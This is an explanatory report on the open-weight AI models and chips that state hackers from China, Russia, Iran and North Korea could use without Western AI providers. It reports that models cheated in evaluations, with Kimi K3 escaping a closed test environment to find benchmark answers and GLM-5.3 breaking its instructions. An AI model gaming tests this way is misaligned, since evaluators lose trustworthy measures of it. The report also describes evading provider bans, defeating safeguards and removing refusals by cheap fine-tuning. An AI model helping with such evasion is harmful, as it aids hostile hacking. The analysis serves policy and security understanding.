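# What AI models and chips Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean state hackers could use without Western providers

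## What it takes to run an AI model without a Western provider

A large language model is a computer program that writes text and computer code by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. The best-known models, OpenAI's GPT (the model behind ChatGPT), Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run in data centres that American companies own or rent, and customers send them requests over the internet. Hackers working for the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have been among those customers. As customers, they depend on a provider that can read their requests, refuse them, close their accounts or stop serving a whole country.

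If the American companies managed to shut these hackers out, what the hackers could use would depend on which models each state can build or download, how many suitable chips it has, and what those chips can run. An operator is a person or team that carries out cyber espionage or attacks for a state. A closed model, such as Gemini, can be used only through its developer's service. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it answers. Self-hosting means running such a model on machines the operator controls, so that no outside company sees the requests.

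### Whom the American companies refuse

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep their main services closed to customers in the four states. *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, an OpenAI help page from December 2026, warns that anyone who uses ChatGPT or its API (the interface through which other software calls a model) in an unsupported country, or offers access there, may lose their account. OpenAI also blocks customers who pay with a method from outside its supported countries. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*, a news item from 2024, names Iran, Russia and North Korea among the unsupported countries. But it reports that OpenAI appeared to have been serving API customers in unsupported countries until it told users in China that their access would end on 9 July of that year.

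In June 2026, Google's list of countries where the Gemini API and AI Studio, its workbench for developers, are available did not include China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It did not include Hong Kong either, although Google has confirmed that it offers AI services there. The list therefore does not cover everything Google sells, and on the same page Google refers people in unlisted places to Vertex AI, its platform for business customers.

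The companies' rules differ more on who owns a customer than on where the customer is located. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve any firm that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions. Its reason, quoted by RTÉ, was that some groups had kept using its services through subsidiaries in other countries and could build applications that ultimately serve hostile militaries and intelligence agencies. The ban also covers firms that use Claude through another company's cloud, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*, and an Anthropic executive put the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars of revenue.

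OpenAI and Google do not refuse customers solely because they are Chinese-owned. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both supply Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent groups as companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military, but the sales are legal. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*, OpenAI says it serves certain Chinese-owned companies in countries where it can apply safeguards and watch for misuse. In June 2026, OpenAI suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Neither article mentions a hacking unit.

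Users get around even the strictest ban. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* describes two cases from the summer of 2026. The payments company Ant gave employees corporate Claude accounts, which they reached through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, let engineers expense personal Claude subscriptions, which they used through VPNs, services that disguise a user's location. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Anthropic told the US Congress it believed Alibaba had created about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, which exchanged more than 28.8 million messages with Claude. Alibaba has not commented.

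Those are companies that mostly want a good coding assistant, but hackers use similar methods. In May 2026 Google linked two China-related groups, which it tracks as UNC6201 and UNC5673, to software that automatically opens premium accounts, gets past bot checks and rotates between accounts. Some of these groups also use relay services that pool accounts at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to IT Brief UK's summary of the findings. Users of such a pool lose little when one account is closed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a probably Russian influence operation returned after an earlier ban, this time to write prompts for video models made by others.

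The companies have been tightening their rules. Since 20 November 2026, any intermediary that gives others direct access to OpenAI's models has needed the company's approval, and an approved intermediary must investigate suspected misuse, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). Governments can also cut access. *New Anthropic Policy* reports that on 12 June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable two of its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for customers everywhere. For now, an operator whom the providers refuse can often get back in, but has to pay for new accounts, risks losing them in the middle of an operation, and leaves a record of every request with an American company. Self-hosting removes all of those problems, but it requires hardware and usually means using a weaker model.

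### What operators use models for

How weak a model an operator can accept depends on the task. Google reported in November 2025 that state hackers from North Korea, Iran and China were using Gemini at every stage of an attack, from scouting a target and writing phishing lures (messages that trick someone into opening a file or giving up a password) to building the channels that control infected machines and carry data out. In a second study, from February 2026, Google also reported uses in coding and scripting, research into publicly known software flaws, and work after a break-in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes one case from that study, in which the Iranian group APT42 used AI models to look for official email addresses.

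Most of these are short, separate jobs. A person asks for a translation, a convincing email or a fifty-line script, then checks the result. A small model, meaning one that fits on a single graphics card, can plausibly do much of this, because the person catches its mistakes before they matter. Sorting stolen documents is similar. The model labels or summarises one file at a time, so a wrong label affects only that file. Operators also have the strongest reason to self-host for this job, because sending the documents to an American service would show the provider what had been stolen.

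Long agent tasks are harder. An agent is a model that works in a loop: it runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, perhaps hundreds of times without a person stepping in. In November 2026 Google described an attack of this kind by Russian-speaking hackers, who used a system called exploit_agent. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, notes that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave noisy traces behind. (Speaking Russian does not make someone a state hacker.)

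A modest difference in quality between two models can determine whether an attack can run unattended, because small errors add up over a long task. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes fewer than 1 in 100. Real agents can notice a mistake and try again, so errors lower their success rate less than in this example.

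Attackers may use different models at different points in their work, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). A unit could run a small model on its own machine to process stolen files and write lures, and use a large one only for the few tasks that need it. OpenAI found that the actors it banned in 2025 were fitting AI into their existing routines rather than building new ones around it. Losing an AI service would slow such a team down, but its older methods would still work.

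### How much memory a model needs

The file that a user downloads consists almost entirely of weights, often called parameters. A large model has hundreds of billions or trillions of them, and they do not change while the model runs. Models read and write text in tokens, chunks of about three quarters of an English word. To answer a request, the computer does a round of multiplication and addition with the weights for every token.

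The processors that do this are GPUs, chips that Nvidia and others first designed for computer graphics and that can carry out thousands of multiplications at once. The weights should sit in memory attached directly to the GPU. On AI chips this is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast and scarce kind. A card's memory therefore sets the first limit on which models it can run, and a simple sum gives the requirement:

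memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually train models with 16 or 8 bits per parameter. Quantization rounds each parameter so that it can be stored in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed to a quarter but somewhat lowers the quality of the answers. Nvidia's H100, the standard data-centre card of recent years, has 80 GB of memory, and servers commonly hold eight of them, or 640 GB in all. A high-end gaming card has 24 GB.

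| Total parameters | Bits each | Memory for the weights | Hardware that holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1,400 GB | 18 cards of 80 GB; in practice three eight-card servers |
| 708 billion | 8 | 708 GB | Two eight-card servers |
| 708 billion | 4 | 354 GB | One eight-card server |
| 37 billion | 4 | 18.5 GB | One 24 GB gaming card |

The largest model in the table is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026 and which is one of the strongest open-weight models that anyone can download. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) gives the download size as 1.4 terabytes, which matches the calculated size. Storing that much takes at least 18 cards with 80 GB of memory each. Cards come in servers of eight, and two servers hold only 1,280 GB, so the model needs three. Three servers hold 1,920 GB, which leaves about 520 GB of working memory for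 the text the model is handling.

Quantization matters most for the middle-sized model. At 8 bits, this 708-billion-parameter model is 68 GB too large for one server, so its owner has to buy a second and link the two. At 4 bits, it fits on one server with 286 GB to spare. The 37-billion-parameter model leaves 5.5 GB free on its gaming card, enough for one user working with fairly short documents.

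Most of the largest recent models use a design called mixture of experts. Much of such a model consists of many blocks, called "experts", and a small built-in selector picks a few of them to process each token. The model's total parameters are all the numbers in it, and its active parameters are the ones it uses for any single token, often less than a tenth of the total. The design greatly reduces computing but doesn't reduce memory use, since the next token may need different experts and all of them have to be in memory. This makes large open-weight models difficult for anyone with few cards, who may have enough computing power to run one but not enough memory to hold it.

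An operator can get round the limit by leaving most of the weights in a server's ordinary memory, which is far cheaper than HBM and easier to buy. This is slow, because the machine has to read every active parameter for each token it generates. With 41 billion active parameters at 4 bits each, that is 20.5 GB per token. If the ordinary memory delivers 400 GB a second, the model generates at most about 20 tokens a second. At that speed, a 500-word email takes around half a minute, which is fast enough for phishing, but a million tokens of output would take 14 hours.

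### How much computing a task needs, and how much training needs

A model can run only if the hardware has enough memory, and the hardware's computing power determines how fast it runs. Running a finished model to get answers is called inference. It is distinct from training, in which the developer creates the model by feeding it trillions of tokens and adjusting its parameters slightly after each batch.

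For inference, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so two operations. Consider a long agent task that gets through 100 million tokens, on a model with 41 billion active parameters:

2 × 41 billion × 100 million ≈ 8 × 10^18 operations

An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. Chips rarely come near their peak in real work, because they spend much of the time waiting for data. At 15% of their peak, eight H100s would together perform about 2.4 × 10^15 operations per second and finish the whole task in roughly an hour.

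Training costs more per token. After each pass through the model the machine has to work out how every parameter should change, which takes about twice as much work again, so the usual rule is six operations per active parameter instead of two. The number of tokens is also vastly larger. With an assumed 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × 41 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 operations

That is about 450,000 times the agent task. The same eight-card server, at the same 15%, would need about 49 years. To finish in three months, a developer would need about 1,600 H100s working together, and this counts only the final run. AI developers also use computing power for research, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), and a team has to try many designs before choosing one. It also needs data and skilled engineers, which extra chips can't replace.

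Fine-tuning lies between the two. It is the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, for instance to improve its Persian or to stop it refusing requests about hacking. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens takes three times as many operations as reading them, so about three hours on the eight cards. Memory is the bigger obstacle, because adjusting every parameter requires several times as much memory as the weights alone. Other methods avoid most of this extra memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on.

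These sums are rough and leave out several things. One is attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, so very long documents need more operations than the sum allows for. Caching reduces the operations needed. An agent rereads its own growing record at every step, and a server that stores the intermediate results from earlier steps does not have to recompute them. If much of the 100 million tokens is such rereading, the actual number of operations may be far below 8 × 10^18, though the stored results take up memory.

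The calculation also assumes that the server runs only this task. A server that handles many users at once makes better use of its chips, but each user needs a separate share of working memory. The one-hour figure implies nearly 30,000 tokens a second, far more than one agent can write, because each new token depends on the last. A single agent could therefore take days over the same task and leave most of the server idle. The owner could get close to an hour only by running many agents in parallel or by giving the model work that is mostly reading.

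### National chip stocks and a single unit's needs

Estimates of a country's computing power are usually given in H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. For chips that cannot perform 8-bit operations, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit speed.

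This unit counts operations and ignores memory, so it is a poor guide to which models a chip can run. The clearest example is the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with export controls (the rules, mainly American, on who may buy or use advanced chips). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts almost 1.5 million H20s as only about 224,000 H100e, or 0.15 each. Yet the H20 has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than the H100 at running a finished model. ChinaTalk's figures also put the older A100 at less than a third of an H100, but its larger version has the same 80 GB of memory as the H100. Eight of these count as 2.5 H100e and can hold any model that eight H100s can, though they answer more slowly.

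The difference between training a model and running one matters a great deal for a state with few chips. A national total of a few thousand H100e is small beside the American companies' fleets and nearly negligible for training a leading model, but it is a poor guide to whether one government office can run a strong model on a rack of servers.

ChinaTalk estimates China's total supply at about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. China needs that supply to train its models and to serve its companies and public. If 100 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day on the model with 41 billion active parameters, serving them would take about 3,200 H100s running day and night at 15% utilization, by the calculation above, with no spare capacity for busy hours. A hacking unit needs 24 cards to run the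 largest model in the table, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of China's estimated supply. It needs eight to run the 708-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, and one gaming card may be enough for writing lures and translating.

A state that cannot train a strong model may still be able to run one. Training takes well over a thousand advanced chips for months, and people who know how to use them. Running a model takes a few servers if someone else has trained it and published its weights. Two dozen data-centre cards are still hard to get under sanctions, but a buyer can find them second-hand, through a front company or in a rented rack abroad, and customs officers are far less likely to notice them than a shipment of thousands.

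## The open-weight models that all four states can download

The strongest models that anyone can download come from Chinese companies, above all Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Once one of them publishes a model's weights, all four states have almost equal access to the files, though they differ greatly in the hardware they have to run the model.

### Sizes, dates and licences

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Weights published |
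|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | about 744 billion | 16 June 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | 27 July 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | about 753 billion | late August 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | nearly 3 trillion | early November 2026 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro, from the spring of 2026, is a little older than these four. The GLM and Kimi models use a mixture-of-experts design, so they use only some of their parameters for each token. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*) and Kimi K3 uses 104 billion (*Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's download page). The Kimi K3 files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026), which still fits on three eight-card servers. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

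The licences would not stop a state hacking unit from using these models, even if it complied with them. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI hardware, reports that Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. That licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the software. The GLM-5.3 licence is nearly the same, apart from one clause that applies above a threshold of $10 billion, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Moonshot places more conditions on businesses. Some companies offering Kimi K3 as a service need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and large products have to display its brand, TechInformed reports. These conditions do not apply to internal use, where nobody outside the organisation gets the software, its outputs or its capabilities. This exemption would cover an intelligence service that runs the model for its own staff.

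Most people download such models from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site based in the United States. If it blocked a country, users there could still turn to ModelScope, a similar Chinese site that Moonshot AI links to. The licences also let others share copies.

American companies also publish weights, but their best open models are weaker than China's. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and the best American model, Amazon's Ergo, 177. An operator who could not or would not use a Chinese model would be about three months further behind with Ergo.

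### Tests of hacking ability

Scores for general ability are a poor guide to how well a model can attack a computer system, so government testers measure hacking ability separately. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short problems in areas such as finding software flaws, analysing programs and cryptography. The easiest 18 suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight required at least ten years' experience.

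At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had been the strongest models four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, a model five months older.

AISI also tested the models as agents on "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a company network of about 20 machines for practising attacks. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released just under seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new.

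AISI used the two sets of results to estimate a lag of four to seven months. It had measured six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The open models also cost less to run than Opus. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Low prices partly make up for weaker performance, because an operator can afford to attempt an attack many times and keep only the attempts that succeed.

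Also in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the same range and adds ExploitBench, a set of test problems from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model has to build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack the system. The score is the number of milestones the model reaches out of 16, and the most serious outcome lets an attacker run any code on the target.

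| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws for which the model built a complete exploit | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the 32-step range | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had done so in earlier tests, and the best of them succeeded in six or seven runs out of ten. One success in ten can help an attacker who has many targets, or whose target does not notice failures. It helps much less against a single well-guarded network, where the first failure may alert the owner.

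CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) comes closest to what an operator would do. The agency downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers, without going through Z.ai. It used a version with 8 bits per parameter and checked that this did not noticeably lower the quality. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking ability and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in general ability.

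The agency still found that GLM-5.2 was well behind the best closed models. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected defenders. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of 285 difficult security puzzles, against 66% for Mythos Preview. Its ExploitBench score was three points higher in the joint test, so differences of a few points between models on this benchmark mean little.

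One of CAISI's results gives reason to distrust close scores on public tests. On a well-known public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Mythos Preview scored 90%. The gap was much wider on a private programming test, which developers could not have trained on, where GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%. GLM-5.2 also did clearly worse on the private test than Opus 4.6, the model it had matched on hacking.

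By the autumn, open-weight models could build complete exploits. When Anthropic's security researchers ran ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Vonk 2026, *Open weights, no brakes*). On a second test, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 had both scored zero. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's and gains if people see open ones as dangerous, but other testers have reached similar results. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman et al. 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits for six real Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

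Models from both Chinese companies have also cheated in tests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks but broke its instructions in other evaluations. Kimi K3 broke out of a closed test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. Cheating can inflate a model's score, and it is also a practical problem for an operator, who needs an agent that follows orders and reports truthfully what it did.

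*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, December 2026) reports the most recent government test, for which the institute built three new ranges with stronger security measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on them as Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, and is the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the hardest range.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

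*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reports that in October, GLM-5.3 matched the level that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The other estimates of the lag range from three months to almost seven.

| Tester and date | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
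| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Several hacking benchmarks | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new simulated networks | 4 to 5 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 months |

Task length explains part of the difference. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on the simulated network, where small errors can add up over more steps. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. A study that 4o4-ai describes compared models by task length, measured as the time a human expert needs, and found GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind.

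Testers usually measure how far an open model lags by finding the closed model that did about as well and subtracting the release dates. But closed models improve in jumps, so the result depends on when they are released. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps it has ever measured, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. After such a jump, an open model can be only four months behind and still much weaker than the best closed models, as GLM-5.2 was in June. In July, Kimi K3's ExploitBench score was less than half that of the best American models.

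Open-weight models lag further in hacking than in general ability in most of these comparisons. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for general ability between January and May 2026, and Raschka's later figure is three. Every estimate for hacking since July falls between four and seven months.

All these figures compare open models with American models whose system-level safeguards, the filters that block dangerous requests, were switched off. AISI and CAISI did this to measure the most the models can do. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the filters on for the public, so a hacker with an ordinary account does not get the models' full capabilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that when the non-profit SaferAI left the filters on, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its hacking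 benchmark, while GLM-5.2 did not refuse a single task.

GLM-5.2 has some safeguards. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests that CAISI sent it, but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, whose wording gave no sign of bad intent. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. Operators who host the model themselves can also remove its refusals by further training, which Vonk estimates costs about $1,200. So a self-hosted GLM-5.3 may well be more useful for building exploits than a stronger American model that keeps refusing.

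### What a network without defenders leaves out

The range "The Last Ones" has no security team watching for intruders and no protective software to block them, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Its builders made sure there is a path to the end, and they started the model inside the network. An attacker on a real network first has to get in, and there may be no such path.

These omissions matter most for espionage, where hackers often want to stay in a network unnoticed for months. A model that tries one thing after another until something works could score well on this range but be detected within minutes on a real network. AISI and CAISI therefore judged only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in.

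The average step reached is also a rough measure. Later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialised knowledge, according to TechInformed, so a model at step 17 of 32 has done less than half the work. When a model gets stuck, AISI cannot tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or lost track of a long plan.

In other ways the tests understate what the models could do for skilled hackers. AISI did not tune its set-up to get the best from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. The models also worked alone, whereas a state hacking unit has experienced people who can take over when the model is stuck and then hand the work back. Vonk gives an example of how much a little help can do. An Anthropic researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention, and it found several unknown flaws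 and combined them into a working attack.

### Small models for one or two cards

The large GLM and Kimi models need at least one full server, even at 4 bits per parameter. An operator with only one or two cards needs a smaller model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a gaming card reached the level of the best closed models within a year. Its later scores suggest this was still roughly true in early 2026.

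Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of general ability, on which GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, scores 144.9. That is between two leading American models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and OpenAI's o3 (147.3), which puts it 10 to 12 months behind the leading American models. It has 35 billion parameters, few enough to run on one gaming graphics card at 4 bits per parameter.

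That estimate is uncertain. With the margin of error, Epoch AI's score for Qwen 3.5 Flash ranges from about 141 to 151 points. The score is for the version Alibaba hosts, and a copy compressed to 4 bits may do somewhat worse.

Older models that need more memory are no better than newer, smaller ones. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, takes up about 60 GB at 4 bits and fits on one 80 GB data-centre card, but it scores only 140.8. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B needs two such cards and scores 145.8. Qwen 3.5 Flash, released seven months after Qwen3-235B, scores nearly the same with less than a sixth of the parameters. As long as developers keep publishing small models, an operator who can't buy more hardware still gets a better one every few months.

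A model at this level should be good enough for the short jobs that state hackers mostly use AI for. Whether it could carry out a long attack is much less certain. The British and American tests above covered only large models, and general scores can be a poor guide to performance on long attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on AISI's short tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been among the best. A small model could well fall further behind, because it has fewer parameters in which to store specialised knowledge. If it also nearly fills the card's memory, there is little room for the growing record an agent keeps of its work.

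### What could weaken the supply

The supply of open-weight models depends on a few Chinese companies that could weaken their models, publish them later or stop publishing them. Moonshot deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the published version solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%.

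The cut doubled the model's failures, lowering the share of tasks it solved from 90.5% to 81%, but Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3% on the same test. The published version therefore lost only about a sixth of the improvement. It also still matched Claude Mythos 5 in a December test run by AISI rather than Moonshot. Other developers may not make such cuts. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solves 85.7% of the tasks by Moonshot's count, so anyone who wants the missing skill can download that model instead. A hacking unit could also try to restore the skill by fine-tuning Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own material, though this might not work.

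Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a service on 14 August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights because of the model's hacking ability. According to noze, it published them on 25 August, three days before its own deadline. An 11-day delay may let defenders fix a few urgent flaws, but it makes no difference to an operator who plans months ahead.

A developer that keeps its best model closed does more to limit the supply. Alibaba has released many open-weight models, but it offered Qwen3-Max, its flagship of September 2025, only as a service. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max, again without publishing the weights. Users of open models have lost little so far. Qwen3-Max scores 144.9 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below Alibaba's open Qwen3-235B. They would lose much more if Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all kept their best models closed, because no American open-weight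 model comes close to theirs.

Beijing seems unlikely to push them in that direction soon. According to The Next Web, Xi Jinping has backed open weights while stressing human control over AI, and China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on cyberattacks. But Moonshot's caution suggests that its view of the risk is changing. Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the cuts came amid growing fear that AI could greatly increase hacking.

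The American government and American companies are trying to slow the Chinese developers by stopping distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. A Chinese company that trains its models partly on Claude's answers skips some of the research that Anthropic had to do, so losing those answers would slow it down. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable.

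The Decoder suggests that distillation could also explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other things. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain very few examples of such attacks. A model that learned mainly from those answers would become good at programming but stay weak at exploits. If that is right, stopping distillation would hurt the general ability of future Chinese models more than their hacking ability, because distillation was teaching them little about hacking.

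Kimi K3.1 Pro is evidence for this view. It came only three months after Kimi K3, and the version without the cuts solved nearly three times as many tasks on Moonshot's test. Maier reports that Moonshot used much more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. A developer can train a model to hack this way without any answers from Claude, by automatically checking whether its exploits work. This training needs a lot of computing power, and Moonshot gets part of its supply from chips outside China.

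None of these measures affects the models that are already public. Moonshot and Z.ai can't recall copies that people have downloaded, and anyone who has a copy can pass it on. Even if every Chinese developer stopped publishing models, all four states could keep using Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges.

The model would become less useful over time, though, because defenders with newer closed models would find and fix many of the flaws it can exploit. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes such an effort in October 2026, with more people and resources going into fixing software after a wave of critical flaws became public. How quickly an old model loses its value depends on how quickly the hackers' targets install those fixes, and some never do.

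## China: chips, domestic services and who can use them

China is the only one of the four states whose companies both train some of the world's best open-weight models and make AI chips in large numbers. It has far fewer chips than the United States, and its companies compete for them. But a hacking unit needs very few, so whether its operators can get access to chips matters more than how many the country has.

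### Estimates of China's stock

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest estimate. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of all the leading AI chips sold in recent years, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owned. Google held about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total. That puts the world total at about 20 million H100e and China's share at a little over 1 million.

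That figure covers only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei that customers in mainland China bought openly. ChinaTalk tried to count all the chips, including those that Chinese companies only rent.

| Source of the chips | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
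| Rented in other countries | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The two estimates are closer than they seem. The legally purchased chips in ChinaTalk's estimate and its 701,000 H100e of Huawei chips add up to 1.16 million H100e, a little under 6% of the world's total. The rest of its 2.8 million is chips that Epoch AI left out: smuggled chips, rented chips, and about 204,000 H100e from smaller Chinese chipmakers such as Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head.

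Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total falls to about 1.8 million H100e, or about 2 million using Epoch AI's higher estimate for smuggling. Excluding rented chips gives the best figure for what China could use without foreign help, because the owner of a data centre in Malaysia can turn a Chinese customer away. The figure is still rough, because ChinaTalk did not subtract chips that have burned out and warns that nobody has independently established how well Huawei's chips perform in practice.

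ChinaTalk also published a second estimate, which starts from the work that China's chips do. Its author added up chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses, and concluded that running finished models keeps about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so this work needs about 431,000 H100e. Training needs another 128,000, which makes roughly 558,000 in all. The author then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has ever bought are working at any moment, because the others are in transit, waiting for installation or idle between training runs:

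558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

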